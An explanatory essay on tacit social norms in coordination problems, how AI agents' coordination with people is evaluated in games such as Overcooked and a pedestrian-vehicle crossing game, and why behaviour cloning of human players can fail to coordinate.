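# Learning tacit social norms to coordinate with people, and whether norms beat imitation

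## What a tacit social norm is, and why coordination needs one

A tacit social norm is an unwritten rule about how to act that the people in a situation share and expect each other to follow. Such norms govern how close strangers stand and who steps aside in a corridor. Philosophers and economists have long studied them as a way to solve coordination problems. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers study them too, because self-driving cars and service robots now have to get past people in streets and hallways.

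Two people, A and B, walk towards each other on a path that narrows at one point to the width of one person. If one goes and the other waits, both get through, and whoever went first saves a few seconds. If both go, they bump into each other, and if both wait, nobody moves. Suppose getting through first is worth 2 points, getting through second is worth 1, and a bump or a standoff is worth 0. The table gives A's points first and B's second.

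| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **A waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Both walkers care only about their own points and reason without mistakes. A should go if B will wait, and wait if B will go, and B faces the same choice. Since nothing in the table separates A from B, any argument for A to go is equally an argument for B to go, and if both act on it they collide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives a dropped phone call as an everyday case with the same payoffs. Each caller would rather the other rang back and paid, but would pay rather than not talk. If both ring at once, both get a busy signal.

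### Several equilibria and no way to choose

These are coordination games, in which each side does best by fitting its action to the other's and more than one fit is possible. The standard tool for analysing them is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. At the crossing, "A goes, B waits" and "A waits, B goes" are both Nash equilibria.

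There is also a third equilibrium, in which both walkers choose at random. If B goes with probability *p*, A earns 2(1 − *p*) on average by going and *p* by waiting. The two are equal when *p* is 2/3, so if each walker goes two times in three, neither can improve by changing. This is the only equilibrium that treats the two alike, and it is a bad one. They bump into each other in 4 encounters out of 9 and stand facing each other in 1 out of 9. Each earns 2/3 of a point on average, less than the full point a walker would get by always giving way to somebody who always went.

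Coordination can be difficult even when people's interests don't conflict. Suppose two people approach each other on a wide sidewalk. They pass if both keep to their right or both keep to their left, and otherwise they block each other. Neither cares which side it is. This is a pure coordination game with two equally good equilibria, and they can't choose between them by reasoning about the payoffs. In a 1988 book, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to derive a single answer from rationality alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their theory implies that two friends choosing separately between two equally good restaurants would each pick at random, and so miss each other half the time. Real people do much better than that on sidewalks, so they must be relying on something besides the payoffs, either a feature of human psychology or a memory of earlier encounters.

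### Focal points, conventions, social norms and formal rules

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a friend in New York on a given day if the two could not talk beforehand. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Such an answer is a focal point, an option that stands out to both sides, so each can guess that the other will pick it. Which option stands out depends on who is choosing. Schelling told the Richmond Fed in an interview that many of his respondents in the 1950s were students, at a time when most men and women in New England attended separate colleges. Couples met in New York, where all the trains came into Grand Central. When he asked later students, they almost never chose the station. A newcomer could not work out the choice of Grand Central from the payoffs of the meeting game alone.

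The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objects that salience is a weak reason to act, because noticing that an option stands out gives nobody grounds to choose it unless the others will choose it too. Precedent supplies some of the missing grounds. David Lewis, who revived the subject in 1969, defines a convention as a regularity in how a population handles a recurring coordination problem. Everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and wants general conformity provided nearly all the others go along. Some other regularity would have worked as well, and all of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the right in the United States is the standard example. People can follow a convention without ever agreeing to it out loud, as in David Hume's example, two centuries before Lewis, of two men in a rowing boat who fall into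 the same stroke without speaking.

A social norm adds a second kind of expectation. Much later work starts from the definition in Bicchieri (2006), *The Rules We Live By*. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies to a type of situation and prefer to follow it on two conditions: they believe that enough others follow it (an *empirical expectation*) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a *normative expectation*). Some people conform on these conditions alone, while others must also think that the rest may punish or reward them. In Bicchieri's example, a person cutting a cake might like a larger slice, especially when nobody is watching, but cuts evenly because she thinks others do and expect her to. If she came to believe that nobody shared evenly or expected it of her, she would stop wanting to.

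Unlike a tacit social norm, a formal rule, such as the law that drivers must stop at a red light, has a written text and officials who enforce it. The penalties for breaking a social norm are informal, ranging from gossip to ostracism, and sometimes there are none. A traffic light also provides a public signal that both sides can act on, which game theorists analyse as a correlated equilibrium, but most narrow paths have no such signal.

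These notions overlap in practice (driving on the right is both a convention and the law), but Bicchieri makes a distinction that matters for the crossing. On her account, conventions solve problems in which people already want to coordinate, while social norms deal with situations where self-interest discourages cooperation. In her example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets nothing. A selfish player always defects. A player who follows a norm of cooperation, and expects the other to follow it too, ranks joint cooperation first and joint defection second. For two such players, the dilemma becomes a coordination game. If either sees the other defect, she may go back to playing the original game.

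The narrow crossing is a coordination game from the start, so in Bicchieri's strict vocabulary "whoever arrives first goes first" would be a convention. But she adds that conventions tend to become social norms when breaking them hurts other people. A trader who uses the wrong hand signal on the exchange floor loses only her own deal, whereas a reckless driver endangers everybody and gets blamed for it. Crossings where somebody can get hurt are like the driver's case, so their conventions tend to become social norms. Work on AI agents tends to use "social norm" for both. For example, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe norms as "shared tacit expectations" in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, a preprint about pedestrians and vehicles at a crossing.

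### What makes a norm tacit

A tacit norm is one that nobody wrote down or negotiated, and that people mostly follow without thinking about it. Bicchieri distinguishes a deliberate route to action, in which a person weighs consequences, from a faster one, in which cues in the situation trigger a default rule from memory in a fraction of a second. She still explains the fast route by beliefs and preferences, but treats these as dispositions that surface only when something challenges them. People rarely notice how loudly they speak or how near they stand until somebody gets it wrong, and then they may get angry. Much of the communication is nonverbal. *Key Gadget*, a blog post by an economist, mentions that people walking in a crowd signal where they are heading and how fast.

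Tacit norms are hard for an outsider to learn, and prohibitions are the hardest. If everybody obeys a rule against staring at strangers, an outsider sees no staring but can't tell from that whether a rule prevents it. Bicchieri gives an extreme example from Colin Turnbull's fieldwork among the Ik, hunter-gatherers on the edge of starvation. They repaired leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and leave them owing a favour, and they hunted alone and in secret to avoid sharing. An observer who counted returned favours would have found very few and might have concluded that the Ik had no norm of reciprocity, even though that norm was why they repaired their roofs at night.

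### A regularity is not yet a norm

A regularity is what people do, while a norm also includes what they expect of one another, and therefore what happens when somebody departs from it. Wearing a coat during winter in Pittsburgh is only a regularity. Bicchieri expects people there to keep doing it, and they presumably expect the same of her, but these expectations don't affect her decision because she wears a coat to keep warm. Somebody who went out without one would only cause surprise.

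Ordinary people seem to draw this line too. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, showed 200 Americans short illustrated stories. In one, a diner finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray-return station and leaves the tray on the table. Participants then thought a norm of returning trays was less likely to exist. If another customer went on to ask the diner to take the tray back, they thought the norm more likely again. A second story, about dropping paper in the street, gave the same pattern. Participants learned about the norm from the objection, since a count of trays left behind would have been the same with or without it.

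Tan and Ong also compared mathematical models of how participants reached these judgements. In the littering story, a model in which both shared norms and personal desires drive behaviour correlated with participants' answers at 0.93, compared with 0.77 for a model with only desires and 0.46 for one with only norms. In the tray story, the desires-only model did as well as the combined model, so the evidence that people distinguish the two causes is uneven. Americans also already know these norms, so the experiment is better evidence that people infer norms from reactions than that they could work out an unfamiliar norm.

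A driver who stops for every pedestrian out of fear looks like he is following a norm of yielding, but whether he is depends on what he fears. If he fears hitting someone, he would stop just as reliably in a city where no other driver stopped and no pedestrian expected him to. He has an independent reason, like the reason for the coat, so his stopping is a personal habit. He might instead fear being shouted at, which only makes sense if other people expect him to stop. Bicchieri counts that fear as one of the ordinary motives for following a norm. The test is whether he would still stop if he came to believe that other drivers did not yield and that nobody expected him to.

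Both drivers behave the same way in ordinary conditions, but they are likely to behave differently when something unusual happens. For example, a pedestrian might reach the kerb, stop to answer the phone and wave the car through. The driver who responds to expectations sees that the pedestrian's expectation has changed, and goes. The driver who dreads a collision may well stay where he is, which leaves him and the pedestrian in the cell of the table where both wait.

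A driver who stops for pedestrians only out of fear is not following a norm, but he can still help create one. If enough drivers stop out of fear, pedestrians will come to rely on it and resent any driver who doesn't stop. Lewis argued similarly that conventions tend to become norms, because people notice that others expect and prefer conformity. Gilbert replied that a tendency is not enough, since a population could in principle keep up a convention forever without blaming anyone for breaking it. That dispute is still open, but at least on Bicchieri's definition, a norm is a fact about a population, so one driver's motives cannot show whether it exists.

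### What it would mean for a machine to have one

In AI research, an agent is a system, usually a program, that takes in information about its situation and acts on it. Its policy maps situations to actions, or to probabilities of actions, such as slowing down when there is a car ahead. Reinforcement learning is one way to produce a policy. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to make the actions that led to more reward more likely. A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of text, which enables it to answer questions and carry out instructions. A prompt is the text that someone gives the model. For example, one prompt that Yang and colleagues used described the crossing task and contained no advice about how to treat the other player.

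In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) define a norm as a function that takes the history of what an agent has done and returns 0 if the agent complied and 1 if it violated the norm. One norm in their simulated world requires agents in the role of cleaner to clean the river within 20 time steps of its becoming more than 30 per cent polluted. A norm defined this way differs from a policy, which selects the next action, because it classifies any behaviour by any agent, including behaviour that nobody has yet shown. Bicchieri makes expectations part of the norm itself, but Oldenburg and Tan put them in each agent's beliefs about which norms everybody else is complying with.

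An engineer could record thousands of people getting through the narrow crossing and train a machine to copy them, a method called behaviour cloning. Yang and colleagues argue that such demonstrations cannot fully reveal the norms behind them, and the two drivers show how that could be true. But this may not matter much, because a large enough set of recordings will include some pedestrians who wave cars through and some drivers who respond. We therefore need evidence on whether an artificial agent can learn norms that the people who follow them mostly cannot state, and whether an agent given those norms explicitly coordinates better with people than one that has only copied what they do.

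## How coordination between people and AI agents is tested

Researchers testing how well an agent coordinates with people must choose a task, a real or simulated human partner, and a measure of performance. The same agent can look good or bad depending on these choices.

### Matrix games and the shared kitchen

In a matrix game, each player picks an option, and a table like the one for the narrow crossing gives the points. Players choose at the same time or take turns. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five such games online. One was a coordination game, in which they measured how often people picked the most common option, because people are easy to predict when most of them pick the same thing.

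Matrix games are cheap to run, and theorists can work out their equilibria exactly. Players don't have to act quickly, so a slow language model can play too. But each player's choice is final by the time the other learns of it. On a real path, B can see A slow down and speed up in response, and A can still change her mind. Researchers can therefore use these games to study what people expect of a partner, but not how people signal to each other while moving.

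For the kitchen task, which adds movement, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, described in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks on a small grid put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, and a game in the experiments lasts 400 time steps. There are five kitchens. In one, Cramped Room, the cooks keep getting in each other's way. In another, Forced Coordination, neither cook can make a soup alone, so they have to agree on who does what.

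Both cooks receive the same points, so neither can gain while the other loses. The task can therefore test whether an agent divides up work sensibly and keeps out of the other cook's way, but not whether it yields when doing so would leave it worse off.

A low score in Overcooked is also hard to interpret. Agents trained by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent practises with copies of itself, often fail with strangers. Perhaps each agent has settled on conventions that strangers don't share. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tested another explanation, that a stranger's movements lead to situations the agent never encountered in training. They trained ten agents separately and then paired them with one another. In the Forced Coordination layout, the agents averaged 199 points with their own copies and 138 with the others. Next, the researchers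 trained ten agents that still practised only with copies of themselves, but started the practice games from situations that had come up between different agents. The gap fell from 61 points to 8.

In two other kitchens it shrank less, from 118 to 71 and from 104 to 44, so clashing conventions may still explain some of the trouble there. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is unsuitable for testing coordination with unknown partners. They also point out that both cooks can see everything and so may never need to communicate.

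### The crossing game

Yang and colleagues built their game around timing and giving way. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, on straight paths that meet at a conflict point. Their only controls are one key to speed up and another to slow down. A program updates the positions 20 times a second. On average, the pedestrian starts 15 metres from the conflict point at 1.5 metres per second, and the vehicle starts 30 metres away at 3 metres per second, so they would arrive together after ten seconds if neither player pressed a key. The pedestrian can reach 3 metres per second and the vehicle 6. As in Overcooked, both players see everything except what the other intends to do.

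Each player starts with 50 points and loses 50/3 of them (about 16.7) for every second spent changing speed, up to a limit of 50. Whoever gets across first gains 50. If *t* is the number of seconds a player spends accelerating or braking, then without a collision

score = 50 − min(50, 50*t*/3) + 50 if the player passes first.

A collision cancels all of this and leaves the vehicle with −100 and the pedestrian with −150. The table shows the results for some typical cases.

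| What happens | First to pass | Other player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold their speed and miss each other | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| One accelerates for a second, the other holds | 83.3 | 50 | 133.3 |
| Both accelerate for a second, then one brakes for a second | 83.3 | 16.7 | 100 |
| Both use up all their points before one passes | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Collision | – | – | −250 |

A smooth pass is worth up to 150 points to the pair, and a collision loses them 250. Yang and colleagues later use these totals, along with who went first, to sort the games into seven outcome categories. Suppose a player can hold speed and collect a safe 50 points, or accelerate for a second and either pass first with 83.3 or crash. Accelerating is the better choice only if the chance of a crash is below about 18 per cent for the vehicle, or about 14 per cent for the pedestrian.

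The nine starting conditions combine three starting positions with three pairs of starting speeds. Some favour the pedestrian, some the vehicle and some neither. In the six conditions where one player has a speed advantage, two players who never touched a key would miss each other and collect the full 150 between them. They would collide only in the three conditions with balanced speeds.

People nearly always sped up in the real games, which averaged 6.2 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.1, whereas a game in which nobody changes speed takes at least nine. The individual scores that Yang and colleagues list imply that human pairs averaged about 83 points combined. The game doesn't penalize players for taking longer, whereas people in real streets are often in a hurry. An agent can therefore raise the combined score partly by pressing the keys less than people do. Yang and colleagues don't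 report how an agent that always held its speed would score, which would be a useful comparison. Such an agent might crash often, but it would earn at least 50 points in every game that ended safely, while the average participant earned about 41 per game against other people.

The 96 participants, half of them women, came in 32 groups of three. In each round, two members of a group played each other while the third played a rule-based program that was aggressive, neutral or yielding, and nobody knew which kind of partner they had. This setup was meant to stop people from learning one opponent's habits or repaying favours. Players saw their role and starting speed during a five-second countdown, and the result afterwards. Each group played 108 games between people, one for each combination of pairing, role, starting position, starting speed and screen orientation, for a total of 3,456 across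 all groups.

### Playing against a recording

Language models answer too slowly to take part in a game that changes 20 times a second, so Yang and colleagues picked out 6,924 moments, called keyframes, from the human games. A player began to accelerate in a third of them, began to brake in another third, and held a steady speed in the rest. At each keyframe, a language model took over that player for two seconds and set a new target speed every half second, while the other player repeated the recorded movements. This is an open-loop test, because the partner cannot react to the agent. Its advantage is that every model and prompt faces the same situations.

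The drawback of replay is that the recorded person was reacting to somebody else. Suppose a recorded driver brakes because the pedestrian is running. If the agent takes over the pedestrian and slows down, the driver brakes anyway, and both end up waiting. A live driver would have seen the pedestrian slow down and driven on. The error can also favour the agent. If it rushes forward in a game where the recorded driver happened to yield, it isn't penalised for being rash. Yang and colleagues limited the replay to two seconds because it becomes less realistic the longer it runs.

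Most encounters are still undecided after two seconds, so Yang and colleagues trained an outcome-prediction network, a small neural network that processes sequences, to forecast how they would have ended. Its input is the most recent second of play, including both players' positions, speeds and estimated times to the conflict point. Its output is the probability of each of three possible outcomes: the pedestrian passes first, the vehicle passes first, or they collide. The researchers trained it on human games and labelled every frame with that game's final outcome. A frame from the first second of a game that ended in a crash therefore counts as a crash example, even though either player could still have avoided the crash.

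Both open-loop measures come from this network. The *collision probability* is its forecast of a collision, averaged over the 40 frames of the two-second window. The *first-passage probability* is its forecast that the player the model controls will go first, averaged in the same way. An agent needs to do reasonably well on both, since one that always stopped would rarely collide but would also rarely go first.

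Yang and colleagues divide the network's raw outputs by 4 before converting them into probabilities, which smooths out sudden jumps but also pulls the three probabilities towards each other. For example, raw outputs of 4, 0 and 0 would normally become 96, 2 and 2 per cent, but after the division they become 58, 21 and 21 per cent. The probabilities are useful for comparing agents with one another and with the recorded people, but they aren't crash rates, so a reading of 21 per cent doesn't mean that about one game in five would end in a crash.

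The test is also somewhat circular, because only the norm-informed agent, whose prompt contains explicit norms, receives information from the network used to grade it. That information is a running measure of how uncertain the network's forecasts have been. Yang and colleagues don't report the network's accuracy on games outside its training data, so it is hard to say how far to trust small differences between agents.

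The prompts also contain a mistake that overstates the penalty for accelerating. They set it at 22 points for every metre per second gained. A vehicle gains 3 metres per second in each second of acceleration, so the penalty comes to 66 points per second, whereas the game deducts 16.7. By the prompts' figure, a single second of acceleration would use up all the model's points. Every version of the prompt has this error, but it may affect the norm-informed agent less, because that agent also gets direct advice on when to accelerate.

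### Playing against a copy of a person

A human proxy is a model trained on human data that stands in for a human partner. It reacts to what the agent does, which a recording can't do, and it can play thousands of games overnight, far more than a person could.

Carroll and colleagues collected about 16 games between people for each kitchen and divided them into two sets. They trained one model on each set by behaviour cloning, which copies recorded actions. Agents could practise with the first model, and the second stood in for a person when the agents were tested. In three kitchens, most of these models scored about as well as an average person when paired with copies of themselves, but in the two hardest they scored much worse. The models also got stuck, sometimes walking into each other repeatedly, so Carroll and colleagues had to add a rule making stuck models take a random action.

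Keeping the two sets apart prevents an agent from practising with the model that later tests it. However, the same method produced both models, so they may share oddities that no person has, such as getting stuck. An agent that has practised with one may therefore be better prepared for the other. Carroll and colleagues repeated the comparison with live people and found the same pattern as with the proxy, but weaker.

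Yang and colleagues also used proxies in the crossing study. They trained four networks to copy human players and entered them in a tournament with networks that copy the language models. Every pair played 1,000 games in each role. An agent's average in such a tournament depends on the other entrants. If many of them are reckless, a cautious agent will do well, even if people would find it slow.

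### Playing against live people

In a closed-loop test, both sides react to each other in real time. To make this possible, Yang and colleagues trained small, fast networks to reproduce the decisions that the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash had made at the keyframes. These *distilled policies* can choose a new speed every half second. The researchers recruited 24 people who had not taken part before, and each played 18 games with each of four agents, for 1,728 games in all. The participants were playing against a network's imitation of the language model rather than the model itself.

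Network delay complicates online tests with live people, because a delayed key press looks the same as a hesitant one. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) describe software that handles this delay by predicting the other player's next input and correcting the game if the prediction was wrong. They did not use this technique in their own test of a fast volleyball game, and they excluded people whose connections were too slow.

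People also learn as they play and adapt to their partner. McDonald and Gonzalez had 18 pairs of people and 23 people with an AI partner each play 20 rounds of Overcooked. The human pairs improved steadily. The people with an AI partner gradually took over more of the deliveries and left the AI more of the other work, but their scores stayed flat. McDonald and Gonzalez think the scores didn't reflect this change because the AI could do most of the job by itself. In such a task, a high team score is weak evidence of coordination.

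### What the scores count

In the crossing game, the self-score is what one player earns and the total score is what both earn together. When one player accelerates for a second and the other holds its speed, the total is 133.3 whoever goes first. If their partners adapt, an agent that always pushes in and one that always gives way could therefore have the same total, but the first would have a self-score of 83.3 and the second 50. The total score measures safety and efficiency, but the separate scores are needed to show who benefits.

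Crashes also lower the average total sharply. If every safe game earned 133.3 and one game in ten ended in a crash, the average would be 95. So two agents with very different averages may behave similarly in most games and differ mainly in how often they crash.

Yang and colleagues paid participants in the human-human games by their rank in points, with the top rank receiving twice as much as the bottom. Partners competed for the same ranks, so helping a partner could cost a player money. The language models were also instructed to maximise their own score. When an agent beats human pairs on total score, it therefore beats them on a measure they were not asked to maximise and had a reason to disregard. Comparing self-scores is fairer in this respect.

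Points also can't show whether an encounter felt comfortable, so researchers have to ask the people involved. A pedestrian might get across safely and still resent how closely the car came. In *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior*, Shaji, Hassan and colleagues (2026) had people and language-model agents solve a colour-matching puzzle in which each held a tool that the other lacked. They then asked the people how satisfied they were and how well they thought the collaboration had worked. Participants liked that the agents took the initiative and explained their plans, but wanted faster responses. Yang and colleagues report no ratings of this kind, so their results can show that an agent is effective but not that people find it considerate.

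### How many independent observations there are

The crossing study has 3,456 human-human games, but they come from only 32 groups, and scores varied widely between groups. The three members of one group averaged 64 points in games against each other, while those of another averaged 13. When the same six people played the rule-based program, the averages were 50 and 39, so most of the difference seems to have come from how the members of each group played together. Across all 96 participants, about 70 per cent of the variation in average scores against people lies between groups. Some of this clustering is automatic, because each crash lowers two members' scores. But hiding the partner's identity evidently didn't make the games independent, perhaps because each person played the same two partners 36 times each and the group developed its own habits.

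This matters for any comparison with human pairs, since a few bad groups can lower their average. If we treat the 32 groups as the independent observations, the human pairs' average total of 83 has a standard error of about 4 points, which is still fairly precise. The live test is weaker because it has only 24 people. Each of them played all four agents, so differences between people should largely cancel out when we compare agents with each other, but not when we compare an agent with the human pairs, who were different people in a different experiment. Yang and colleagues used Welch's t-test, which assumes independent samples, even though the same people played every agent. If they also counted each game as a separate observation, their significance levels are hard to trust.

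### Whether people know the partner is an AI

Yang and colleagues told the 24 participants in the live test that they would be paired with other people, as in the earlier experiment, but all of their opponents were AI agents. Afterwards, nobody reported having suspected this. McDonald and Gonzalez similarly showed people with an AI partner a fake waiting room, as if another player were about to join.

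Researchers use this deception because people may treat an AI differently. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, ChatGPT made decisions on behalf of a real participant, who kept the winnings, so treating the AI badly still cost a person money. Even so, people behaved worse towards it in all five games. In the coordination game, 69 per cent picked the most common option with a human partner and 60 per cent did with ChatGPT. The share willing to trust their partner fell from 74 to 62 per cent, and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 56 to 49 per cent. Adjusting ChatGPT to the personality of the participant it represented did not help.

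The drop disappeared when people could not tell who was deciding. In some versions of the experiment, participants could secretly hand their decision to ChatGPT, and they did so about 41 per cent of the time. Their partners expected this to happen often but treated the unknown decision-maker about as well as they treated a person. So people seem to behave differently only when they know, rather than suspect, that they are facing an AI.

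These results call for caution because participants who knew about the AI made two decisions side by side, one for a human partner and one for an AI, which may have encouraged them to make the choices different. The games also involved no movement or danger, whereas a pedestrian has strong reasons to coordinate with a car whoever is driving it. Still, the crossing study measured how people treat an agent that they believe may well be a person, while people in a real street can often see that a car has no driver. They might trust it less and hang back, or walk out in front of it because they expect it to stop. Telling half the participants in the crossing game what they were playing against would help to show which.

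## Why copying human behaviour can fail to coordinate

Behaviour cloning copies people by training a network to predict what somebody did in each recorded situation, and the agent then does whatever the network predicts. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, trace its use in driving back to 1988. The method is attractive for tacit norms because nobody has to put the norm into words or design a score that rewards following it.

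Suppose there are *n* recorded games with *H* decisions in each, and that at decision *h* of game *i* a person in situation *x*ᵢₕ took action *a*ᵢₕ. The plainest version of the method chooses the policy π that minimises

L(π) = (1/*nH*) Σᵢ Σₕ 1[π(*x*ᵢₕ) ≠ *a*ᵢₕ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the policy and the person differ and 0 if they agree. L is therefore the share of recorded decisions that the policy gets wrong. In practice, engineers often train a network that outputs probabilities, and minimise the log loss, −Σ log π(*a* | *x*), which is large when the network gave a low probability to what the person did.

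If the situations are few enough to list, the best policy under the log loss is π(*a* | *x*) = *N*(*x*, *a*)/*N*(*x*), where *N*(*x*) counts how often situation *x* occurs in the recordings and *N*(*x*, *a*) counts how often action *a* is taken in it (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Equilibria from Data*). If 70 out of 100 pedestrians sped up in some situation, the copy speeds up 70 per cent of the time. The formula would divide by zero for a situation that never occurs in the recordings, so Freihaut and colleagues let the copy pick every action with equal probability there.

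Such a copy could coordinate badly with people for several unrelated reasons, and some of them are much easier to fix than others.

### Small errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

Suppose a cloned pedestrian slows slightly where a person would have kept walking. The pedestrian is now a little further back than those in the recordings, and the car is a little nearer. The network was trained on few examples like this, so its next prediction is more likely to be wrong, and that error takes the pedestrian even further from the recorded situations. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), researchers have known that errors compound in this way since the first cloned driver in 1988.

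An average crossing game involves about 12 decisions, one every half second. Suppose the copy loses one point for each bad decision and errs in 1 per cent of the situations that people get into. If it always recovered at once, it would lose 0.12 points per game on average. If it never recovered, it would lose a point at every decision from its first error onwards. Its average loss would then be at most 0.01 × (12 + 11 + … + 1) = 0.78 points if the errors were spread evenly over the game. If they all fell on the opening decision, the copy would err there in 12 per cent of games and lose 12 points each time, an average of 1.44 points per game.

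In the worst case, the loss can grow with the square of the number of decisions, as Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010. *Safety Meets Speed* (2025) gives the bound as *T*²ε, where *T* is the number of decisions and ε the error rate. If a game is twice as long, the loss could therefore be four times as large.

One remedy is to correct the copy as it plays. An algorithm called DAgger lets the copy act, asks the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached, and retrains it on the answers. The bound then becomes μ*T*ε, where μ is the most points that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over straight afterwards. In the example, the loss is at most 0.12 points if μ is 1 point, but the bound is 1.44 again if μ is 12, so correction doesn't lower it. μ is likely to be large at a crossing, because an unnecessary half second of acceleration just before the conflict point can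 cause a crash that no expert could undo. Early in the game, the same mistake loses about 8 points.

The quadratic bound may also be too pessimistic about plain cloning. Foster and colleagues studied copies that use the same network at every decision and are trained with the log loss on a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation. They proved that the score these copies lose grows only in proportion to the number of decisions. If the total score has a fixed range however long the game lasts, as it does in the crossing game, the shortfall need not grow at all. Correction by an expert cannot improve on these bounds without further assumptions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) had reached a similar conclusion about the worst case. Foster and colleagues also cloned a simulated walking robot and an Atari player, and found that the copies did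 not fall further behind as the tasks got longer.

People don't fully meet these assumptions. They don't always do the same thing in the same situation, and Foster and colleagues found that with such demonstrators the quadratic growth can return when points build up at every decision, unless mistakes are recoverable. Their analysis also assumes that the network can represent the policy behind the recordings. The crossing recordings come from 96 people with different habits, and a network that sees only the current encounter may be unable to represent them all.

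Continuous actions, such as a steering angle or a target speed, are harder to clone. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the loss can then grow exponentially with the number of decisions, and that longer demonstrations don't prevent it. A common remedy is action chunking, in which the network predicts several actions at once and carries them all out before taking a new observation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that over *H* decisions, errors can multiply by 2^*H* without chunking and by about (*k* + 1)^(*H*/*k*) with chunks of *k* actions. Over 12 decisions, that is a factor of 4,096 without chunking and about 125 with chunks of four. In the crossing game, limits on speed and score would keep the losses from growing nearly that much.

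Chunking works better for a robot arm than for an agent at a crossing, because an agent that commits to two seconds of movement can't respond if the other player changes course. The 2026 paper found that a network can get the same benefit by making a new decision at every step from a slightly older state, but that network would also react late to the other player.

### Averaging two good choices

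Suppose a pedestrian is walking at 1.5 metres per second and will reach the conflict point at the same time as a car. Half of the recorded pedestrians sped up to 3 metres per second and crossed first, and the other half stopped and let the car go. Both choices worked. An engineer now trains a network to output a single speed *c*, with the squared difference from the recorded speed as its loss. The average loss is

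½(3 − *c*)² + ½(0 − *c*)²

which is smallest at *c* = 1.5. The copy therefore keeps walking at 1.5 metres per second, which none of the recorded pedestrians did, and if the car holds its speed too, they collide. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because the loss is 2.25 at this speed and 4.5 at either of the speeds that people chose.

The network can avoid this by predicting the type of action first. The imitators that Yang and colleagues trained output a probability and a separate speed change for each of three actions (accelerating, braking and holding speed). Training adjusts only the speed change for the action the person took, so pedestrians who stopped have no effect on how much the imitator speeds up when it accelerates.

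During play, however, these networks always take the most probable action. If 51 per cent of people accelerated in some situation and 49 per cent braked, the network accelerates every time. Having it choose at random according to its probabilities would restore the variety, but people who act differently are usually responding to something that a random choice ignores.

### Cues the agent cannot see

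Suppose two people meeting at the narrow path follow a rule that whoever nods first waits. Each walker is the first to nod in half of their encounters. They always get through. Going first earns 2 points and going second earns 1, so each walker averages 1.5 points. An engineer records their positions but not their faces, and trains a copy of walker A on the recordings. The copy goes first in half of its encounters and waits in the other half, as A did.

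Walker B still follows the nods. Whether B goes or waits, the copy does the same thing as B half the time. So in a quarter of encounters both go and bump into each other, and in another quarter both wait. Each walker's average falls to 0.75 points, half of what people earned, even though the copy goes first exactly as often as the person did.

The nod coordinates the people as a traffic light would, so they are playing a correlated equilibrium. Cloning the players one at a time keeps how often each of them goes but loses the connection between their actions. An engineer could keep that connection by cloning both players together, as a single policy that outputs a pair of actions. But this only works if one system controls both players or tells both what to do, and no system controls the person at a crossing.

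One fix could be to let the agent see the cue, for example by adding a camera that records faces. Movement also helps, because walkers can adjust after their first choice. If both set off, one can still slow down, and a copy trained on enough such moments can learn to respond. The crossing game has no faces, and the networks receive both players' positions and speeds.

But even there, the players may have relied on something other than the last second of recorded movement, which is all the imitators receive. For example, the groups of participants seem to have developed different habits. If one group got used to letting the car go first and another didn't, an imitator trained on all 32 groups has little evidence of which habit its current partner has. It would need a longer memory, or some information about which group its partner comes from.

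### Copying people's mistakes

The theoretical guarantees for cloning compare the copy's performance with the demonstrator's, even when the demonstrator performs badly. In the crossing game, a perfect copy of the average participant would score no better than human pairs did and crash just as often.

Some of the behaviour that cloning copies would be inconsiderate rather than mistaken. Suppose a driver speeds up towards a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb, and she stops to let him through. Cloning treats the recorded acceleration as a correct action in that situation. The loss is the same whether she was happy to wait or was frightened.

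Engineers can leave bad games out of the training data, but they need a way to recognise them, and scores are a poor measure of courtesy. If the driver accelerates for a second and the pedestrian holds her speed, the game's total score falls in the best third of the range, even if she found the driver rude. Leaving out failures also removes examples of people recovering from them. Yang and colleagues use this to explain why their models trained to imitate only the best games did worse than those trained on all the games.

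Low-scoring behaviour may reflect a preference rather than a fault. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, describe an Overcooked kitchen where cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are far away. They trained an agent with practice partners that had learned by self-play and had all settled on onion soup, because it scores better. When the agent met a partner who fetched tomatoes, it kept adding onions, and the mixed soup scored nothing. Keeping only high-scoring human games could cause the same problem, since it would remove the games of people who like tomatoes.

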